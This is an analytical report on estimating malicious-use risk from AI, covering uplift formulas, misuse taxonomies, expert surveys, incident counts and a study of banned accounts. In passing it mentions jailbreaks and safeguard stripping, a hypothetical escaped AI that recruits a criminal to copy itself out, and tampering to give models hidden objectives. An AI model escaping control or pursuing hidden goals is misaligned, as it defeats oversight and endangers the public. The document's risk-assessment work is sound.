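# Malicious Use of Advanced AI: Assessing the Risk Under Rapid Progress and Competition

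## What malicious use is and what an assessment has to estimate

Malicious use of artificial intelligence, or misuse for short, is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, a group or a state to cause harm. The people who do it range from pupils making fake nude pictures of classmates to state-backed hackers breaking into foreign networks. Most concern is about general-purpose models, which write text and code or carry out tasks on a computer for whoever asks. A model that can repair a program can use the same skill to help write malware. Governments took up the subject together at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which led to a recurring scientific review. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), puts malicious use first among three families of risk.

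Much of the worry that this risk will grow rests on two claims. The speed claim is that capability grows so fast that safeguards fall behind, and misuse rises as a result. The competition claim is that rivalry between developers, or between states, weakens safeguards and so increases misuse. A developer is the company or institution that trains a model and decides how to release it, and safeguards are everything a developer does to stop a model from helping with harm, from filtering its training data to banning accounts. Both claims are about amounts, so nobody can test them without deciding what to count.

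### Where malicious use begins and ends

The other two families in the review by Bengio and colleagues are malfunctions and systemic risks. A criminal who clones an executive's voice and talks an employee into wiring money commits malicious use. An AI agent that runs a power grid, lacks the information that a line needs maintenance, and burns the line out has malfunctioned. If employers hire fewer junior writers because AI has spread through the trade, that is a systemic effect, with no attacker and no fault in any system. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

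Malicious use doesn't depend on whether the software worked. The voice cloner in the example worked perfectly. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, has coders judge the use that led to the harm, so a system that did what its makers designed it to do can still be a case of misuse. But the study defines misuse more broadly than malice, as any use outside the purpose the provider gives for the product, so its count can include people who were reckless or merely inventive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws the line at human intent, as does most of the literature. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from published frameworks, finds that writers consistently attribute the risks under "malicious actors" to humans acting on purpose, while they generally present unfair discrimination and false information as things an AI system causes unintentionally.

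*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of how it plans to prevent severe harm, uses a narrower definition, which requires that the user act against the developer's intent. That suits a company deciding how to protect its own product, but it excludes developers who build tools for harm, such as the makers of "nudify" apps. An assessment of the whole risk needs to include them.

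Some cases involve both misuse and malfunction. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that has escaped its developer's control and recruits a criminal to help copy it out of the building. People more often confuse misuse with the capability that makes it possible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several anonymous rounds, and they listed "dangerous capabilities" separately from "weapons and cyberattacks". Harm belongs in the second category if it requires a person to use the AI as a weapon. A model that can write malware has a dangerous capability as soon as training ends, but there is no misuse until somebody uses that capability.

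### How a model reaches people, and who can stop misuse

Who can prevent misuse depends on how the developer releases the model. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can monitor and refuse any request. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards a careful developer might use. The developer in this example trains the model to refuse harmful requests and checks the identity of account holders. Classifiers, which are separate programs, screen each request and answer for dangerous content. The developer bans users who repeatedly seek harmful answers and reports the worst of them to the police. It also pays for reports of new jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards) and retrains its systems against them every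 24 hours.

Restricted access is the same arrangement with fewer users. In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, as *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. The general public got Fable, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos, with safeguards lifted in some areas. By November, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for the less guarded version through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The developer's control here depends largely on vetting, so an impostor who passes it faces fewer obstacles afterwards.

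Fable also shows that a developer can still change a closed model's safeguards after release. A jailbreak of the model prompted US export controls, and the developer then added a classifier. On 1 July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases".

None of that is possible with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer can filter the training data, test the model before release, or release it to progressively larger groups of users, but cannot recall copies after publication. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual offenders. Removal does little against a determined offender who already has a copy and can retrain the model until it stops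 refusing. Theft of a closed model would be worse than an open release, because the thief would have a more capable model and no reputation to protect. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

Hospitals, banks and power companies can fix their own weaknesses, and AI can help them do it faster. This makes them harder to attack whichever route the attacker takes, even if the attacker has full use of a capable model.

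### The quantity to estimate

Developers mostly manage misuse through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold back release. A developer's safety framework is the document that sets out its thresholds, tests and responses. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that this practice measures ability but not risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard has reduced the danger or whether that reduction is enough. An assessment has to estimate harm to answer those questions.

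A simple version needs three numbers. Suppose N people attempt some kind of attack in a year, and each would succeed with probability p₀ using the tools that exist without the model. Once the model is out, a share g of them get a capable model's help despite the safeguards, and their chance rises to p₁. The rest stay at p₀. Expected successes go from N × p₀ to N × [g × p₁ + (1 − g) × p₀]. Subtract the first from the second and write u for the rise, p₁ − p₀, and this remains:

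**Added successful attacks = N × g × u**

Multiplying by H, the average harm of a successful attack, gives the added harm. The formula assumes each person makes one attempt a year. If people make more than one, N has to be the number of attempts, not the number of people.

The term u is uplift, the increase in an attacker's probability of success from using the model instead of tools that are already available. Because u is a difference and not a ratio, a model that triples a one-in-a-million chance has a u of only two in a million. The three terms multiply, so a model adds nothing if no attacker can get help from it, however capable it is, or if it is no more useful than a search engine, even when it is unprotected.

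An estimate of the risk a model adds depends on what "without the model" means. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets the baseline at little or no use of AI, which is right for estimating how AI as a whole has changed the risk. A developer about to release another model needs to compare it with what is already on the market. Bengio and colleagues call the difference made by a single release its marginal risk, and warn that small marginal increases can add up to a large one. Ten developers could each correctly show that their own release changed the risk little, even if the combined change was large.

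The share g is easy to get wrong in a similar way. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so g depends on the least protected model that is still good enough to help. No developer can lower g alone once such a model is available elsewhere.

Clymer and colleagues work with a fuller version. For any scenario they put the yearly risk at

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the damage from each success, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model. So a and D correspond to N and H, and the average rise in p corresponds to g × u. What the fuller version adds is an account of how safeguards work, which is by costing time. Take an attacker who needs answers to r requests and could put Q requests per day to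 an unprotected model. That takes r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests costs a further E(r) days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after r/Q + E(r) days, and some will have given up by then. A safeguard that costs an afternoon changes almost nothing, while one that costs months outlasts the patience of most people. The single number g compresses all this into a share who get through.

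Both versions hold the number of attempts fixed. Clymer and colleagues list this among six assumptions, some of which they admit are false, though they think a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. There is reason to doubt it in practice. Murray and colleagues built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, each with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success, and the damage. They estimated how AI shifts each factor by questioning nine security experts about one scenario and using language models to simulate experts for the others. AI raised the total risk in seven of the nine, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The pattern is still a warning that AI may bring in new attackers and bigger targets as well as better odds. If attempts go from N₀ to N₁ and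 harm per attack from H₀ to H₁, the added harm becomes

N₁ × (p₀ + g × u) × H₁ − N₀ × p₀ × H₀

which shrinks back to N × g × u × H when AI leaves N and H alone. The short form is a fair approximation where would-be attackers exist already and lack only skill, and it understates the harm where AI creates the attackers.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made such an estimate for one narrow case, a lone attacker who tries to start an epidemic. The calculation starts with the number of people with relevant training, applies the shares who could succeed technically, would try and would escape detection, and ends with the expected deaths. If future models crossed two specified thresholds of helpfulness and developers added no further protection, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths would rise from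 2,000 a year to 14,000. Part of that rise comes from Righetti's assumption that people without doctoral training would be twice as likely to try. The 90% range around the 14,000 is 1,200 to 305,000. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five practised forecasters, gave a median of 8,000 with a range about as wide. An estimate like this can show which inputs the disagreement comes from, but it cannot settle whether the risk is tolerable.

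### Where speed and competition enter

Fast progress mainly raises u, because a more capable model gives an attacker more help. It also raises g if safeguards lag. If N and H stay constant, misuse grows whenever g × u grows, so safeguards keep pace only if they cut g at least in proportion to the rise in u. If u doubles, g has to fall by at least half, so harm can increase even while safeguards improve.

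Competition mainly affects g. A developer that delays a release to strengthen its safeguards loses customers, while most of the harm from weak safeguards falls on other people, which economists call an externality. Race models describe mathematically how far rivals will trade safety for speed in order to arrive first. Competition may also speed up capability gains and so raise u. That effect belongs under the speed claim, and an assessor who also enters it under competition counts it twice.

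The competition claim is really two claims joined end to end. Competition has to weaken safeguards, and weaker safeguards have to produce more harm. Let c stand for the strength of competition and s for the strength of safeguards. The effect of competition on harm, with u held fixed, is then

N × H × u × (change in g per unit of s) × (change in s per unit of c)

and if either bracket is zero, so is the whole. The evidence for the two comes from different places. For the link from competition to safeguards, one has to look at developers, and ask whether they test less or release sooner when a rival is close, and whether they would have done so anyway. Weak safeguards have other possible causes, including plain technical difficulty. Nor does haste always loosen them: Anthropic wrote that in order to release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly" it had set the safeguards to block too much, and accepted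 that they would catch harmless requests. For the link from safeguards to harm, the evidence lies with attackers. They may move to the weaker model and succeed more often. Or they may gain little from it, because they had the same help elsewhere or because something other than knowledge was holding them back.

Opinion surveys tend not to separate the two links. In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated "competitive dynamics" and dangerous capabilities as the joint most severe of 24 risks, at 3.49 on a five-point scale. The description they rated covered AI races that increase the risk of releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems", which includes malfunction as well as misuse. The ratings show that informed people are worried about racing, but are poor evidence on either link.

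The phrase "harmful deployment" can likewise refer to a developer's act or an attacker's. Bengio and colleagues use "deployment" to mean putting a system into operation for users, so a harmful deployment would be a developer's release of an under-protected model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes people who "deploy AI systems to cause harm", which makes deployment the attacker's act. A developer's careless release raises g for every attacker at once, but it may hurt nobody if no one exploits it. An attacker's deployment is one of the N attempts, and it can happen even when the model's developer did everything right. Calling the developer's act "release" and the attacker's act "malicious use" keeps them distinct. Sometimes one person does both, as when a criminal strips the safeguards from a downloaded model and rents it out to others.

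## Choosing the categories of misuse to assess

An assessor cannot give N, g, u or H a single value for all misuse, because a phone scam using a cloned voice and an engineered epidemic differ in all four. The assessor therefore has to divide misuse into categories first. Experts have done this in several ways, and the choice affects the overall estimate, because assessors usually don't estimate harms that fall outside their categories.

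### Four ways to divide the field

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) presented an early scheme in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of an Oxford workshop in February 2017. They sorted threats by the kind of security they endanger. The digital category covers hacking and phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). The physical category covers armed drones, autonomous weapons and tampering with machines such as driverless cars. The political category covers propaganda, faked video and mass surveillance. They expected AI to widen existing threats, since cheaper attacks let more people strike more targets more often. They also expected it to create new threats and to make attacks more effective, better aimed and harder to trace. They therefore expected both N and u to rise. They looked only five years ahead, and they excluded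 a "race to the bottom" on safety between developers because the developers in such a race need not be malicious.

Bengio and colleagues use four categories: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. They narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capability. A harm's absence from their list therefore doesn't mean they judged it small.

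*The AI risk repository*, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is much broader. Its compilers took 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorted them into 24 kinds under seven headings: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors and misuse, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems. Only three of the 24 kinds come under misuse. The average framework covered eight of the 24 and the fullest covered 20, so an assessor who uses a single framework will probably miss many kinds of risk. The repository has no figures for likelihood or severity, and its compilers haven't yet tested whether outsiders would sort a new risk the same way they did.

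The fourth list comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes, under seven headings, operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's investigators picked the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and could only pick from what people try to do with Claude, the company's family of models. Claude doesn't generate images, which may be why fake sexual pictures have no heading.

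The table shows how each scheme categorizes the main kinds of harm. A dash means the scheme has no category for that harm.

| Kind of harm | Brundage and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | *The AI risk repository* | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | Digital security | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Scams and fraud |
| Fake sexual images | — | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | — |
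| Propaganda | Political security | Influence and manipulation | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Influence operations |
| Cyberattacks | Digital security | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Cyber operations |
| Biological and chemical weapons | — | Biological and chemical risks | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Biological misuse |
| State surveillance | Political security | — | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Surveillance |
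| Conventional weapons | Physical security | — | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Conventional weapons |
| Seizure of power | — | — | Power centralisation (outside misuse) | — |
| Copying a rival's model | — | — | — | Distillation |

### Who attacks, and what they still lack

AI supplies only part of what an attack needs, and the remainder varies by category of misuse. When that remainder is large, even a very capable model may add little to the attack's chance of success.

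Fraud and sexual abuse require the least from the attacker. Attackers include organised scammers, abusive partners and schoolchildren, and AI gives them a convincing voice, face or personality. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. A fraudster still has to find victims, keep their trust and collect the money, which can take human labour. One network of fake dating apps hired real people for the video calls that its AI personas couldn't make. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate needs little beyond a photograph and an app. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said somebody had made intimate images of them in this way without their consent.

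Propagandists have more trouble reaching an audience than producing text. They include state institutions, party supporters and marketers for hire, and AI lets them write in bulk, in the right dialect and under invented identities. In an experiment with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda moved opinion by 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. But Bengio and colleagues point out that distributing content often costs more than writing it, and that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated. AI is therefore likely to help a state broadcaster, which already has viewers, more than a newcomer with 50 fake accounts.

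Attackers quickly came to do less of the work in cyberattacks themselves. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described AI systems that lost track of long attacks and needed people to help them recover from simple errors. By September, Anthropic reported that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations it described, from scouting the target to extracting the data. People chose the targets and reviewed what the AI returned. The attackers were suspected state groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. Some ran campaigns alone that Anthropic judged would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Attackers still need a way in, such as a stolen password or a flaw that defenders haven't fixed, and a buyer or victim who will pay.

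Someone who wants a biological or chemical weapon still has far more to do after the model has answered. A model can explain procedures, troubleshoot failed experiments and help design molecules, but the attacker must still get equipment and controlled materials and carry out difficult work by hand. Bengio and colleagues report a dispute over whether AI mainly makes experts faster or enables novices to make a weapon. For an assessor, this is largely a dispute about N, because novices far outnumber experts.

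The known biological cases do little to settle whether misuse should be defined by intent or by potential for harm. All five that Anthropic describes involve working scientists, and the company doesn't assert that any of them meant harm. Their research could serve a weapons programme or a vaccine, so these are not established cases of misuse under a definition that requires deliberate harm. An assessor who counts potential instead of intent will include a lot of legitimate medical research. One who requires proof of intent may find no cases until an attack, since a competent state programme would hide its purpose, sometimes even from its own researchers.

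State agencies and their contractors account for most of the surveillance cases, where AI replaces programmers and analysts. One Chinese intelligence unit that had once needed many teams shrank to a single office and produced thousands of investigations a month. Such agencies also need data from phone networks, cameras and official registers, which most governments can get. Similarly, the weapon builders Anthropic caught were using Claude to write guidance, control or targeting software for hardware they already had and understood. In both categories, the model mostly saves time and wages for people who could have managed without it, though perhaps years later or on a smaller scale.

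### Where the lists disagree

Whether state surveillance is misuse depends on whose rules apply. Brundage and colleagues count any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, which includes a government spying on its critics. Anthropic applies its own usage policy, which forbids surveillance without consent. The company also bars users in some countries, and it closed the accounts in two of its biological cases for breaking that rule. An assessor who relies on a company's count of misuse cases is therefore also relying on its terms of service. The better test is whether people get hurt, so the assessment should include surveillance of dissidents.

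It doesn't fit the usual method well, though. There are few governments, so N is small, but one system can cover a whole population. Safeguards on closed models may also come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so closing the account stopped further design work but didn't shut the system down.

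Conventional weapons raise the same question of legitimacy more sharply, because armies develop them lawfully and call the work defence. An assessor who includes them has to say whose weapons count. Broad categories are a further problem. *The AI risk repository* has one category for malware, pathogens, autonomous weapons and explosives, and Saeri and colleagues, who used it in their survey, acknowledge that it ranges from national weapons programmes to lone attackers with off-the-shelf tools. A single estimate for both would be hard to act on, because an identity check might stop the lone attacker but would not stop an army with its own models.

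None of the four schemes has a misuse category for seizing power with the help of AI, although such a seizure would be deliberate and would harm the people who lost their freedom. *The AI risk repository* lists "power centralization" as a socioeconomic harm and defines it as wealth and power concentrating among those who control AI, which can happen through ordinary commerce without any plot. Bengio and colleagues come closer when they discuss tampering, in which someone interferes with a model's development to give it hidden objectives. Some researchers fear that this would let a small group secretly steer highly capable systems. Others expect security measures to prevent it, and nobody has shown that it would work in practice.

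The omission matters because most methods for estimating misuse assume that the attacker is a customer. A plotter inside a developer or a government might control the model outright. Refusals, classifiers and account bans would then be irrelevant, and g would be close to one from the start. Assessing this risk requires a separate risk model that considers internal checks on staff and leaders instead of safeguards against users.

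Only Anthropic's list includes copying a rival's model through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation is a normal way to make cheaper models, but Anthropic objects to covert campaigns that use fraudulent accounts. It attributes such campaigns since February 2026 to seven laboratories in China, the largest involving more than 151 million exchanges. Anthropic treats this as a safety matter because, it argues, the copy gains the original's abilities but not its safeguards. In its own research, a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects.

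That argument is plausible, but it comes from the company that loses business to the copies. Copying a model also differs from the other six headings because it harms the developer immediately but harms everyone else only if somebody later uses the copy in an attack. It resembles the release of an open-weight model in this way, and an assessor should treat it the same way, as something that raises g for fraud, cyberattacks and the other categories. Also giving it its own category would count the same harm twice.

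### What 272 experts expect

None of these schemes ranks its categories by danger. Saeri and colleagues tried to do so by asking 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the MIT repository's 24 kinds of risk. In this Delphi study, the experts saw the whole panel's answers and reasons between rounds and could revise their own. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. The results came out in June 2026.

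Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ran from 34 to 163. For each risk they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. The levels covered ten areas of harm, including deaths, money, infrastructure, rights and democracy:

- negligible: at most minor injuries, or losses under $10,000
- minor: serious injuries but no deaths, or losses up to $1 million
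- substantial: 1 to 99 casualties, or losses of $1 million to $100 million
- severe: up to a million deaths, or losses of $100 million to $10 billion
- catastrophic: more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy

The experts made their estimates for two futures. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they do now and add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the panel's average probability of catastrophe for the four risks most relevant to misuse and competition.

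| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None fell below 5%. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose it, so the experts disagreed widely on priorities.

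The figure for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, but the study doesn't establish that races are easier to control than weapons. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigations short, so one expert may have pictured a treaty and another a reporting rule. They also note that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall. The drop reflects optimism about unspecified measures, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the measured effect of any policy.

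### Why the percentages are not frequencies

Each figure, including the 21%, is an average of experts' personal judgements. Saeri and colleagues say it summarises "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". An insurer can put the yearly chance of a house fire at 0.3% by counting fires and houses, but there is no comparable set of past five-year periods with advanced AI in which to count catastrophes. The interval of 12.0 to 21.6% for competitive dynamics shows roughly how far the average might shift with a different sample of similar experts. If the experts all share a mistaken assumption, the average can be wrong even when the interval is narrow.

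The figures may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and these respondents rated the risks they specialise in. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35%, although these estimates are lower partly because one tournament set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues found that their results were within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, but this is weak reassurance because 20% and 2% also differ by a factor of ten.

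The definition of catastrophe causes more trouble. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a trial showed that some current losses already exceeded the lower figure. According to comments from the panel, however, AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks have already passed a threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently $100 billion spread over five years. On that reading, the catastrophe is already happening and consists of millions of thefts. Another expert who rated the same category may have been thinking of a pathogen that kills a million people. The 21.0% average for weapons and cyberattacks combines both interpretations, and readers cannot tell how much each contributed to it.

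Nor can an assessor add the categories together. The 18 risks that reached 10% would come to at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability. The cause is overlap. Suppose a developer hurries out a model to beat a rival, the model can help design a pathogen, and a terrorist uses it to start an epidemic. That single event belongs under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. For any two categories A and B the correct sum is

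P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

and the survey didn't ask about the last term. If one catastrophe always accounted for all three categories, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%, the largest of the three figures. If they never coincided it would be 59.1%, the total. Even this range is generous to the data, because it treats the answers of three different groups of experts as the beliefs of one person.

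Saeri and colleagues chose the MIT categories partly because they considered them mutually exclusive. But they concede that dangerous capabilities and weapons overlap in practice, and *The AI risk repository* states that some risks span several domains. A more serious problem is that the 24 categories include causes as well as harms. Competition, for example, does not kill people directly, but it may make a deadly epidemic more likely. Dangerous capabilities and competition are inputs to the formula, while weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and propaganda are the harms to which an assessor applies it. Sorting the list this way removes most of the double counting.

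### Frequent harms or rare catastrophes

An assessor has to decide how much weight to give everyday harms relative to severe ones that may never happen. In one hypothetical category, criminals commit 100,000 frauds a year at an average loss of $5,000, for a total of $500 million. In another, an attack that would cost $1 trillion has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, so the expected annual loss is $1 billion. Measured by expected loss, the attack matters twice as much as the fraud. But if its true chance is one in ten thousand, its expected loss drops to $100 million and the fraud matters five times as much.

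Another year of data would improve the estimate for fraud but barely change the one for engineered pandemics. A year without such a pandemic has a 99.9% probability if the annual chance is one in a thousand, and 99.99% if it is one in ten thousand, so observing one does little to show which estimate is right. Records are incomplete even for frequent harms. Bengio and colleagues note that most evidence on fake content comes from incident databases rather than systematic measurement, and that victims often stay silent out of embarrassment. Surveys and better reporting could fill those gaps, but they cannot produce a statistical record of engineered pandemics.

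Assessors who work only where the data are good will devote most of their effort to fraud, fake images and routine hacking, and may overlook irreversible events that could do the most damage. Ranking the categories by expected harm alone, however, means relying on a guess. It is more sensible to assess frequent harms and rare catastrophes separately. Frequent harms can be used to test whether faster progress or weaker safeguards lead to more misuse, because a few years of records can show the answer. For rare catastrophes, assessors have to estimate each step separately, give a wide range, and decide how much to spend on prevention before the evidence is available.

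Results from one account apply only partly to the other. If weaker safeguards led to a wave of scams, that would show that criminals notice and exploit weak safeguards. But it would be weak evidence about epidemics, because a would-be bioterrorist who gets past a refusal still has to work in a laboratory, while a scammer has little left to do.

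## Reading the record of known misuse

Different observers of AI misuse see different parts of an attack. A developer can read what a customer asked for and what the model answered, but usually can't follow the operation once it leaves the service. Victims call in security firms after a break-in, so the firms know the damage but have to infer from traces whether the attacker used a model. Police forces and fraud agencies count complaints and add up losses, which is the closest anyone comes to measuring H, the average harm of a successful attack. Their figures can rarely separate out AI, because someone defrauded over the phone seldom knows whether AI generated the voice. Incident databases collect cases of every category, mostly from the press, so they depend on what journalists have noticed.

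No single one of these records is enough to fill in the formula. A developer's list of banned accounts gives some evidence of how many attackers get help, but not of uplift, because it doesn't show what they would have managed without the model. A fraud agency can report that losses rose by a fifth without being able to tell how much of the rise AI caused. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers may leave no trace with any developer. If many attackers switch to running models this way, the lists of banned accounts will get shorter while misuse stays the same or grows.

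### Why incident counts are not rates of harm

The most quoted figures come from the AI Incident Database, an open archive of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The annual total had stayed below 100 until 2022. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects cases from news in many languages, and its numbers are much higher. Its monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

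Neither figure is a count of malicious use. One of Stanford HAI's examples is a chatbot that produced antisemitic posts shortly after its developer loosened the filters, which is at least partly a failure of the product. The incidents also differ in how much harm they represent. Another example is a whole wave of romance scams in which fraudsters used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong, with an unknown number of victims.

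A bigger difficulty is how a case gets into a database at all. Suppose M harmful events happen in a year, somebody recognises a share a of them as involving AI, and a share r of those reach the press and then the database. The year's count is

**count = M × a × r**

If a rises from 20% to 31% while M and r stay constant, the count rises by 55% with no additional crimes. Journalists have had good reason to look harder for AI since 2022, and developers have begun to give them cases. When Anthropic published its threat report in September 2026, a single CyberScoop article, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, described four hacking operations from it. A developer can therefore raise the count just by starting to publish its investigations. The bias could also reverse, because reporters may stop mentioning AI once it is an ordinary part of fraud, and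 a would then fall.

The two databases have different weaknesses. Human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database, which makes its records more reliable but slower to appear, and skews them towards English-language media and prominent cases. The editors also keep adding incidents from past years, so last year's total is provisional. The OECD's software collects more widely but checks less. Both databases show a steep rise, but they draw on much the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

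Incident counts also need to be compared with how much people use AI. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, a 55% rise in incidents would mean fewer incidents per use, although the total harm could still have grown. Surveys come closer to measuring a rate because they ask a defined group the same question. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Among those affected, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This looks more like repeated trouble at the same sort of firm than a problem spreading to new ones. The survey covers companies and every kind of AI failure, so it can't establish the trend in misuse, but a similar survey about fraud or fake images could.

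### The study of 832 banned accounts

Developers hold better data than the press, and Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) published the largest developer dataset discussed here in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They analysed 832 of the accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and logged 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques.

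Most of these people wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered.

Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the threat the person poses, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add these parts together, whereas the usual risk formula multiplies them. They chose addition because multiplication would give a zero to someone who used Claude to build working malware but has no known victim, and the company wants to catch that person early. As a result, the score ranks accounts by how much attention they deserve rather than predicting harm, so scores could rise in a year when the accounts did no more damage than before.

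The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both periods, so the change was in the kind of help people sought. Tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while searching a compromised network for accounts rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28). Guru and colleagues conclude that people of low or moderate skill now use models during live break-ins, work that used to distinguish a small group.

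Some of the pattern comes from the scoring itself. The 54 accounts whose users moved through networks averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole set, and Guru and colleagues call this movement the strongest marker of a dangerous actor. But their method already gives such activities some of the highest weights, so these accounts were likely to score above average.

The highest score, 100, went to the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The suspected state-sponsored operation broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. It stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of the attack after another and decide what to do next, while most attackers had used the model as an adviser. A table of shares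 counts this campaign as one account among 832, the same as a beginner with a half-finished virus, although it may have done more harm than hundreds of the other accounts combined.

### More dangerous attackers, or better detection

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise from 33.5% to 56.1%. How much it would have to contribute can be worked out. Let q be the true share of malicious accounts that are medium risk or higher. Let k be how many times likelier such an account is to end up in the study than a low-risk one. The share s that the study observes then follows

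**s / (1 − s) = k × q / (1 − q)**

If detection improves equally for every kind of account, k doesn't change, and so neither does s. Better detection can explain the result only if it improved more for dangerous accounts than for harmless ones. The left-hand side rose from 0.50 in the first half to 1.28 in the second, a factor of about 2.5. If the attackers didn't change at all, k must have grown by the same factor within six months.

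That is a lot, but it is possible. Uncovering the espionage campaign gave Anthropic a strong reason to search for others like it. Accounts that do more also leave more evidence, which made them more likely to meet the study's requirement for sufficient detail. An intermediate case seems more plausible than either extreme. If k started at 1 and grew by half, the true share of riskier accounts would still have risen substantially, from 33.5% to 46%.

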